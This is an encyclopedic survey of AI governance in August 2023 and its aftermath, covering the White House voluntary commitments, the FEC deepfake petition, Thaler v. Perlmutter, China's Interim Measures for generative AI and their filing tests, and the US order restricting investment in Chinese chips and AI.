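# AI governance worldwide in August 2023

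## AI rules in August 2023 and the month's smaller decisions

AI governance consists of the laws, official guidance, court rulings and company promises that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Three of its larger events in August 2023 fell within a week. The US president ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology, thousands of people tested commercial chatbots at a hacker conference, and China's rules for public generative AI services took effect. Governments, agencies and courts also made smaller decisions that month, most of them requests for advice or plans for further study.

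Nearly all of this activity concerned generative AI, models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which opened to the public at the end of November 2022, runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so companies and governments worry that the weights will be stolen. Chatbots had been in mass use for less than a year, and legislators had had little time to write laws for them.

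The European Union was working on the broadest law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and places stricter duties on the riskier ones. The European Parliament voted for its version on 14 June 2023, but the final wording was still under negotiation, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2023), a survey by the Canadian law firm McMillan. White & Case's *AI Legal News Summer Roundup* (2023), a digest from another law firm, said the Act could be adopted towards the end of the year. Spain created its own AI supervision agency on 22 August, before the Act was final.

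The United States had no AI statute, but general laws still applied. On 9 August, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law settled a lawsuit that accused a tutoring company of programming its recruitment software to reject older applicants, according to White & Case's *Edition 4 of the AI Legal News Summer Roundup* (2023). For the most advanced models, the government relied on promises that seven companies had made to the White House in July. China had published binding rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, on 13 July.

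These instruments differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. Breaking a binding rule, such as a statute or an agency regulation issued under one, has legal consequences. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no penalty of its own, although US consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public about what they do. A consultation imposes no obligations. An agency publishes questions, collects written answers and then decides whether to act.

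| Date (2023) | Who | What happened | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 August | US president | Signs the order on investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI | Order; the Treasury must write the detailed rules |
| 10 August | US Federal Election Commission | Votes to seek comment on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | Consultation |
| 10 August | US Department of Defense | Announces Task Force Lima | Internal study |
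| 10–13 August | DEF CON 31, a hacker conference | Hosts the public test of chatbots | Voluntary test |
| 15 August | China | The Interim Measures take effect | Binding rule |
| 18 August | US district court in Washington | Rules that a machine cannot be the author of a copyrighted work | Court ruling |
| 22 August | Spain | Creates an AI supervision agency | Government decree |
| 30 August | US Copyright Office | Opens an inquiry into generative AI | Consultation |
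| 31 August | UK House of Commons committee | Calls for an AI law | Recommendation |

### The July commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) named the seven firms that made the commitments on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. The most detailed concerns red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. The companies agreed to do this internally and with outside experts, looking in particular at help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hacking, a model's capacity to control physical systems or copy itself, and bias.

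They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, but not text. The remaining promises were to publish reports on each major new model's abilities and limits, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

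Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not cover the chatbots people were using in August 2023. The text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models to be exceeded. Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected to this limit in letters to 13 AI companies in the middle of the month, as the law firm Akin (2023) reported. He argued that people can misuse or steal less capable models too. Eight more companies signed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). For them, the White House set the threshold at the signing company's own most advanced model, so that the commitments also applied to companies behind the leaders.

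Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed this using public evidence up to the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by then, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

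A low score here is fairly weak evidence of a broken promise. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public document, yet only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models and had few weights to guard. A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, because the company might have done the same things without promising to. The study does establish that, a year and a half after the first companies signed, an outsider could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised.

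### Deepfakes in campaign advertisements

Campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election had already begun to use deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings. A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, pointed to fake audio of Elon Musk and Adolf Hitler from Donald Trump's campaign, and to fake images of Trump with the public health official Anthony Fauci from Ron DeSantis's. Patlan, Lau and Tolentino (2023) reported those examples in *August 2023 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*, along with a University College London study in which listeners recognised AI-generated speech only 73% of the time and training barely improved their accuracy.

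The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law. On 13 July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to clarify that the existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content in campaign material. An advertisement would be exempt if it carried a conspicuous notice that the content was AI-generated and did not show real events. The commission had split 3–3 in June over whether it had any authority in the matter. On 10 August it voted to seek public comment on the new petition, which did not commit it to making a rule. Sean Cooksey, who chaired the commission in 2024, recorded the vote as unanimous.

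The dispute over authority comes from the wording of the statute, which contains two prohibitions. A candidate, or anyone working for one, may not purport to speak, write or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them, and nobody may pose as acting for a candidate or party in order to raise money. Public Citizen argued that a campaign that broadcasts a fabricated video of its opponent saying something disgraceful has misrepresented the opponent in the sense the law forbids. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, had argued in June that the FEC's power reaches only a campaign that misrepresents itself as acting on another candidate's behalf. A campaign that lies about an opponent under its own name does not obviously do that. On either reading, a private citizen with no link to a campaign who posts the same video and asks for no money seems to fall outside both prohibitions.

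The commission received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024 it decided against writing a new regulation. The Federal Election Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) explained that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers the fraud by any means, including AI. The commission would apply it case by case. It also adopted an interpretive rule, a statement of how it reads the existing law. The Federal Election Commission's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) listed AI-assisted media, forged signatures and altered documents as examples of the means covered. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) explained that a regulation made after public comment has the force of law, while an interpretive rule is guidance and does not bind campaigns.

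The FEC soon lost the quorum it needed to decide cases individually. By October 2026 it had only two members and could not enforce the law ahead of the midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reported that as of 2 December 2026 the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, the longest such gap in half a century. In practice, the 2023 petition produced a restatement of existing law, but from the spring of 2025 the commission could not apply it.

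### Copyright

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture that his AI system, the Creativity Machine, had generated. He named the machine as the author and claimed the copyright as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused in 2019 because the work had no human author. On 18 August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell of the US District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright".

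The D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author. It refused to consider Thaler's fallback argument, that building and using the machine made Thaler the author, because Thaler had not preserved it before the Copyright Office.

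The case covers a work that nobody claims a human made. Most people who use an image generator write instructions, choose among the results and edit them. Judge Howell expected hard questions about how much of this makes someone an author. On appeal, Judge Patricia Millett stressed that the human-authorship rule requires the author to be a person but allows that person to use AI to make the work.

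On 30 August, the U.S. Copyright Office asked for comments on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models, how much developers should disclose about that use, the legal status of AI output, and output that imitates a human artist's personal attributes (*Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). First comments were due on 18 October and replies on 15 November. The Office meant to use the answers to advise Congress and guide its own regulations.

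Copyright holders and AI developers were already in dispute over training, the question with the most money at stake. On 9 August a group of news and media organisations, including the Associated Press and Getty Images, published an open letter asking that developers obtain consent before training on their material. On 28 August OpenAI asked a California court to dismiss most of the claims in two lawsuits by authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman. White & Case noted that OpenAI did not deny copying the books for training. OpenAI argued that the authors had not shown any particular output to be substantially similar to their work. Thaler's case had no bearing on this dispute, since it concerned ownership of a model's output rather than the use of material for training.

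### Defence

On 10 August the Department of Defense announced Task Force Lima, under its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. In the founding memorandum, quoted by Akin, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks told the group to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. Its findings were to go to an internal council on responsible AI and then inform policy. The announcement did not impose requirements on companies or ban any uses of AI.

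A day earlier the White House had opened a related competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, with almost $20 million in prizes for teams that use AI to find and repair software flaws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would run it for two years with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Canada's draft code

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have put binding duties on companies, but it was moving slowly through Parliament, and a committee was to consider it only in the autumn. In the meantime, the federal industry department proposed a voluntary code for generative AI, modelled on the American commitments, and asked for comments on its elements. According to McMillan, these covered accountability, transparency, safety, fairness, reliability and human oversight. The department described the code as an interim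 measure until the Act passed. The draft did lead to a code, which Wang and colleagues count among the main voluntary measures on AI worldwide. Their general complaint about such measures also applies to Canada's, since a company that signs and then does little faces no penalty.

South Korea was at an earlier stage. Its science ministry formed a group of 41 experts in four subcommittees to discuss how to regulate AI, including issues of personal information, copyright and security. According to White & Case, the discussions would inform a plan for AI legislation due in late 2023.

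### The UK summit and the UN advisory body

The British government was preparing an international summit on AI safety. It had put Matt Clifford, chair of the state research funder ARIA, and Jonathan Black, a former senior civil servant, in charge. The *Data Policy Digest*, the newsletter of the British campaign group Connected by Data, reported that in August the government had still not announced a date, that Clifford thought it too early to say whether China would be invited, and that civil society groups feared being left out. By the end of the month, the summit was expected in early November.

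British ministers preferred to let existing regulators apply a set of general principles and had no plan for a specific AI law. The House of Commons science and technology committee disagreed, and in an interim report on 31 August it urged the government to introduce AI legislation in the next session of Parliament. It warned that other countries' frameworks might otherwise become the default even if they were less effective. The committee also wanted discussion at the summit to be based on its list of twelve challenges, which included bias and liability.

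The summit met at Bletchley Park. Another summit, held in Seoul in 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Wang and colleagues class as voluntary, like the White House promises of 2023. In August 2023, the United Nations was inviting the public to nominate members for a new High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 11,201 US adults between 31 July and 6 August. Patlan and colleagues reported that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38% in December 2022. This view was more common among people who had heard a little about AI (58%) than among those who had heard a lot (47%), though concern had risen sharply in both groups.

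The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute commissioned the second survey, which covered policy. YouGov questioned 1,001 registered voters between 18 and 21 July. Of these voters, 72% preferred slower AI development and 8% preferred faster. While 82% did not trust technology companies to regulate themselves, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI.

The institute that commissioned the poll stood to benefit from results like these. It launched that same August, under its director Daniel Colson, to develop government policies against the most extreme risks of AI. Some of the questions were also easy to agree with. For example, 86% agreed that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event", which a person can accept while thinking the chance tiny. The preference for slower development is harder to dismiss, because a gap of 64 points is far beyond the sampling error of a poll this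 size, and because Pew, which had no policy to promote, also found growing unease in a much larger survey that asked a different question. Neither result shows how much these voters would have given up for slower development, or whether AI would have changed anyone's vote.

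## China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force from 15 August

Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content. The other six were the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security.

Much of the regulatory system was already in place. In March 2022 China introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. A provider able to influence public opinion had to enter its algorithm in a CAC registry within ten working days of starting its service. Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, followed in January 2023, using the same registry and adding requirements to mark the output. The law firm Han Kun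 (2023) explained that these rules require both the company that runs an application and the company that supplies the underlying model to file. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, traced the whole series of rules to the government's fear that AI would weaken its control over public discussion.

### The main articles

Under Article 2, the measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, according to Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Separate rules take precedence for news, publishing and film, and The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*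 expected tighter control in those areas.

Article 4 requires output to adhere to "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of social and civic ideals. Output may not promote subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, damage the national image, or spread false and harmful information. Providers must also guard against discrimination and respect intellectual property.

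Articles 7 and 8 cover model development. Training data must come from lawful sources, and using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis. Many developers pay annotators to tag data or grade answers. Providers must give these workers clear written rules, train them and check samples of their work.

Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content, even though users prompt the answers. Article 12 requires providers to label generated images and video. Under article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity".

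Foreign services fall under the rules if the public in China can use them. Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against those that don't comply, which in practice means blocking them. Under Article 21, officials punish most violations using older statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those statutes don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, publish a criticism or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious.

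### What changed from the April draft

The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, thought that several of the later changes reflected objections from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and from research institutes tied to ministries. The draft, in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), differs from the final text on these points:

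| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No express exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Services able to sway opinion; no mention of timing |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it | Provider takes effective measures to improve it |
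| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Remove it promptly and correct the model; no deadline |
| Users' real names | Provider must require them | No such duty, though the Cybersecurity Law may impose one |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No ban |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or cut off | Provider may also warn them or limit functions |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own |

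For developers, the change on accuracy mattered most. Language models sometimes get facts wrong, so almost any chatbot would have breached the draft soon after launch. Developers also could not have vouched for the truth of training data drawn from billions of web pages. The final text requires reasonable effort, which a company can document. It also drops the three-month deadline, so developers don't have to retrain to a fixed timetable, which is expensive for a large model. The deleted fine was too small to matter much to a company like Baidu, which would have more to fear from suspension of its service, a penalty the final text keeps.

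The final text expanded some duties, requiring providers to report illegal content to the authorities and to give inspectors technical and data support. Sun and Zeng read this support as access to the training data itself, whereas the draft had asked only for descriptions.

### How article 17 became approval before release

Article 17 appears less strict than the draft because it no longer says that the assessment must come before launch, and it refers to the 2022 registry, where companies file after they start. In practice, though, affected services had to complete both steps before launching, as the law firm Covington was already telling clients in *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg* (2023).

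*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise, gives the fullest account of the procedure. It draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers said that the old algorithm filing continued, largely as a formality, and that the CAC had added a second filing for generative AI models open to the public. In the second, officials, or possibly contractors, tested the model. If they disliked its answers, the company adjusted the model and tried again. By withholding acceptance of this filing, the CAC turned registration into licensing. Bit Wise warned that the sources contradicted each other on some details, such as whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents.

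Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot fits this account. The CAC listed it among 41 filed deep-synthesis algorithms on 20 June 2023, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*. But it stayed in restricted testing until the night of 30 August, when the authorities approved the first group of chatbots. Baidu opened it to everyone within hours and announced 31 August as the official launch date.

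Reports differ on how many organisations were in that first group, but the best figure for the night itself is the eight listed by KrASIA. Six were companies: Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin Group, Zhipu AI, Baichuan, SenseTime and MiniMax. The other two were research bodies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023), citing people familiar with the matter, gave only "a handful". DW's *Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* (2023) named three that had opened their chatbots: Baidu, Baichuan and Zhipu AI. Sun and Zeng cite a report of eleven approved companies, but that was the count by 4 September.

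### The tests

The first companies went through this without a published pass mark. A government standards committee known as TC260 supplied one on 29 February 2024, in a technical document numbered TC260-003. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the police ministry. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of core socialist values (8), discrimination (9), commercial violations such as copyright infringement (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (2). The provider, or an agency it hires, then runs these checks:

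| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
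| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Before collecting data from a source, the provider must also sample it and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Answers are checked three times, by people, keyword lists and classification software.

The second refusal test prevents a developer from passing the first with a chatbot that refuses anything touching on politics. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the chatbot may decline no more than 15 in 300, so it has to be able to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way. The 90% mark for answers looks lenient, since a model could pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. It is probably only the minimum for the paperwork, with officials applying a stricter standard when they try the chatbot themselves, given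 what the lawyers told Bit Wise about repeated rounds of testing.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, replaced TC260's requirements on 1 November 2025. It keeps every figure in the table but moves all except the 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit on data sources to an appendix "for reference". It adds rules for models that run on a phone or other device, which must have their own keyword filter and keep safety logs. It drops a passage in which TC260 had told providers, without setting any tests, to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or help to make biological weapons.

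### A worked example

Suppose an insurer in Guangzhou has trained two models. Its staff use the first to summarise claims, and the second will run a chatbot that anyone can download.

The Interim Measures don't apply to the claims model, but general law does, so the insurer still needs a legal basis for processing its customers' personal data. The Measures might apply if the insurer sells the model to other insurers. Hogan Lovells' *China finalizes generative AI regulation* found it unclear whether supplying other businesses counts as serving the public, and Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes treat products for companies as if they served the public.

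All the duties described above fall on the chatbot, including those on training data, annotators, marking and illegal content. Before opening it, the insurer would go through roughly these steps:

1. It files its algorithm in the national registry. The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide to filing, lists the papers: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment and a summary for publication.
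2. It builds its keyword list and question banks, runs the tests and corrects the model. Senior managers, including the company's legal representative, sign the report.
3. It submits the model filing through the provincial cyberspace office. The package includes the report, the user agreement, the annotation rules, the blocked keywords and the test questions.
4. It gives officials test accounts and retrains the model until they are satisfied.
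5. The provincial office passes the filing up to the national CAC. Once the CAC accepts it, the chatbot can open, and the insurer must display the model's name and filing number.

The process is shorter if the insurer builds its chatbot on another company's filed model and calls that model directly over the internet, because it then only has to register with the local cyberspace office.

### Counting the filings

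The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024 (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC accepted an average of about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in 2026. The figures above exclude applications that took the shorter route, which numbered 435 by the end of 2025 and 955 ten months later.

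These figures are good evidence that the system lets many services through, but not of how strict it is, because the CAC publishes only successes. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can always change the model and reapply, but some may keep reapplying for a long time or give up. The number of unsuccessful applicants is hard to estimate. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45% had filed, but academic institutions had made 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them. The totals are also cumulative, so they may include services that have since closed.

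### Later rules

The Measures are still called "interim", and the CAC was still accepting filings under them in November 2026. China has since added further rules to supplement them. Measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, go beyond article 12 by requiring a hidden label in the file as well as a visible one. Zhitong Finance (2025) reported that Beijing's cyberspace office combined the two sets of requirements at the end of that year. It required applications already on the market to display their filing details and to label their output under the new measures.

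China issued separate rules for human-like companions in 2026, but these services go through the same filing system. The 133 new filings in the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 included one companion service and three services that run on phones. A general AI law has been slower to arrive. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted a model law in 2023, and Sun and Zeng pointed out that it was not limited to services for the public. If Parliament adopted that approach, the exemption that covers the insurer's claims model could disappear.

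### Help for industry or censorship?

Zhang argues that the Interim Measures do little to protect the Chinese public and chiefly encourage the industry. The final text mostly repeats existing law, leaves hard questions such as copyright in training data undefined, and adds articles that promote shared data and computing power. Zhang expects officials and courts to treat this as a signal to enforce the Measures leniently, because the state is both an investor in AI and a large customer, the economy was weak in 2023, and American restrictions on chips had made falling behind more damaging. Zhang expects this to give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over Western ones but also to increase the risk of accidents.

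Others expected the rules to hold companies back. Zhang cites Helen Toner and colleagues, who warned in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that regulation could become an obstacle to Chinese innovation. The final text appeared later and is softer than the April draft, which addresses part of their concern. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, compared the two versions and still concluded that control of information was a top priority. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy whom Bit Wise quotes, described the filing as closer to a licensing regime than to simple registration. Zhang is inconsistent on this point, calling the assessment a licensing requirement in the article but reporting, in a passage that Bit Wise quotes, lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register.

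On public chatbots, the evidence favours Sheehan. Officials test a model before release and can block it, and everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content to be the officials' main concern. The published tests also support this view, because the bank of questions that a model should refuse has to cover only the first two groups of risks, socialist values and discrimination. Zhang's argument is stronger for everything else, because the Measures don't apply to companies that don't offer their models to the public, and the duties on accuracy and training data require only effort. China's government seems to be strict about subjects such as Tiananmen and lenient about copyright.

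The burden on small firms depends largely on whether they train their own models. Zhang thought that limiting article 17 to services that influence opinion would spare start-ups, but the CAC has applied it to public chatbots in general. A start-up that trains its own model needs much the same compliance systems as Baidu, including a list of about 10,000 keywords updated weekly, and has far fewer users to spread the cost over. One that builds on a filed model avoids most of this but depends on a larger company's model. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline model filing and make compliance cheaper. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up with applications.

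## The US order of 9 August on investment in Chinese chips and AI

Six days before China's chatbot rules took effect, President Joe Biden signed an order on investment in Chinese technology companies. The US government already had two ways to keep sensitive technology from China. Export controls limit what companies can send abroad, including software and technical know-how, and the government had tightened them in October 2022 for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Inbound screening, run by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), lets the government block foreign purchases of American companies.

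Neither power stopped an American from buying into a Chinese company. A US manufacturer might need a licence to sell a chipmaking machine to a Chinese factory, but a US fund could freely finance a Chinese company building its own version. *A New National Security Instrument* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this gap "a conspicuous missing piece". In 2018 Congress considered proposals on outbound investment (investment by Americans in companies abroad) but weakened or dropped them, partly because of pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). In July 2023 the Senate voted 91–6 to make investors report such deals, without banning any.

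### The order and its reasoning

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14105* (2023) is based on the claim that American investors bring Chinese companies more than money. It lists "intangible benefits" such as prestige, management help, contacts with other investors and skilled staff, and access to markets. A start-up backed by a famous Silicon Valley fund, for example, finds it easier to hire engineers and raise its next round. The order also argues that China removes the barriers between civilian and military industry, so commercial advances can strengthen its armed forces.

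To authorize the order, Biden declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad. The administration therefore did not have to wait for Congress, but the policy depends on the president renewing the emergency each year. Biden renewed it in August 2024 and Donald Trump in August 2025.

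The order covers three sectors: semiconductors (chips), quantum information technologies and AI. An annex names one country of concern, China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Americans must report notifiable transactions to the Treasury and may not make prohibited ones.

The order Biden signed on 9 August 2023 directed the Treasury to write the rules but did not itself restrict any investment. The Treasury asked for public comment the same day, with a deadline of 28 September. It received 60 letters, published a full draft in June 2024 and issued the final rule on 28 October 2024. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025, according to the US Treasury, almost 17 months after the order was signed, and Americans could legally continue investing until then.

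### How the rule works

The rule, known as Part 850 after its place in the federal regulations, binds US citizens and permanent residents, US companies, and anyone in the United States. AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), a copy in an online collection of AI laws, sets out the covered transactions. They include buying shares, making loans that carry a share of profits or a board seat, building new operations in China, and entering joint ventures with Chinese partners anywhere in the world. They also include stakes in foreign funds that the investor knows are likely to invest in the three sectors in China.

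What happens next depends on the Chinese company's work:

| Sector | Investor must report | Investor may not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Less advanced chips | Chip-design software, chipmaking machines, advanced chips and packaging, supercomputers |
| Quantum technology | Nothing | Quantum computers and their key parts; certain sensors and networks |
| AI | Systems for certain uses, or above a lower limit on training compute | Systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or above a higher limit |

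The largest exception is for publicly traded shares, along with mutual funds and similar products. Another covers passive stakes of up to $2 million in investment funds, or of any size if the fund contractually agrees not to use the money for covered deals. These exceptions don't apply if the investor gets more than the usual protections of a minority shareholder. The rule also exempts shares that employees receive as pay, and the Treasury can exempt a deal in the national interest.

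Investors decide for themselves which tier a deal falls into, after a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", whereas CFIUS reviews deals one by one. They have until 30 days after completion to report a notifiable deal to the Treasury, and may receive only an automatic acknowledgement. The reports therefore inform the government about deals without giving it a chance to block them beforehand.

The penalties are much heavier than those in China's Interim Measures. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. It can also force the investor to sell a prohibited stake. For wilful violations, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and sentence an individual to up to 20 years in prison.

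The rule is also meant to stop Americans from evading it through foreign companies and funds. A US company must report its foreign subsidiaries' notifiable deals and take reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. An American executive at a foreign fund may not direct a deal that would be prohibited for an American, but can comply by staying out of the decision.

### The tests for AI

According to CSIS, in 2023 the Treasury was considering tests based only on what an AI system was for. The final rule keeps such tests. Investors may not back the developer of a system designed exclusively, or intended by its developer, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They must report an investment if the developer intends its system for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots.

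Relying on use is difficult because a general-purpose model has many uses. A chatbot developer can truthfully describe its product as an office assistant while the same model helps someone write malicious software. The US Treasury therefore added limits based on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, in sections 850.217 and 850.224 of its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). Investors must report investments involving models trained with more than 10²³ calculations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros), and investments are banned above 10²⁵. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the ban starts at 10²⁴.

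An investor can ask a developer how many calculations it used to train a model, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But a fixed limit goes out of date as developers find ways to get better results from the same number of calculations. A later model can be more capable than an earlier one and still fall below the limit. The Treasury promised to reassess the limits periodically.

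The Treasury also considered applying the rule to the whole AI sector. It rejected that option in 2024 because the economic cost would have been much greater and the rule would have covered commercial systems with no bearing on national security.

### A worked example

Suppose a California fund wants to buy $5 million of new shares in each of three private Chinese companies. All three train general-purpose chatbots, and none plans a military use or any other use on the Treasury's lists.

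Researchers commonly estimate the training compute of a language model as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the developer trains it. The six comes from roughly two calculations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For these companies the estimates would be:

| Company | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Rule in force since 2025 | Proposal of October 2026 |
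|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10²² | No report needed | Banned |
| B | 70 billion | 10 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Report within 30 days | Banned |
| C | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Banned | Banned |

Small changes in the facts would alter the results under the current rule. If A intended its model to control robots, the fund would have to report the deal. If B had trained mainly on biological sequences, its 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations would exceed the lower limit, and the fund could not invest. The fund also could not invest if B were on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. If the fund knowingly bought into C anyway, the civil penalty could reach $10 million, and the Treasury could make it sell the shares.

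The last column reflects a draft rule that the Treasury issued on 22 October 2026. *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (WilmerHale, 2026) explained that the rule would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system". The term here means AI, not only machines far beyond human ability. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) traced the term to an order of 29 September in which Trump renamed AI.

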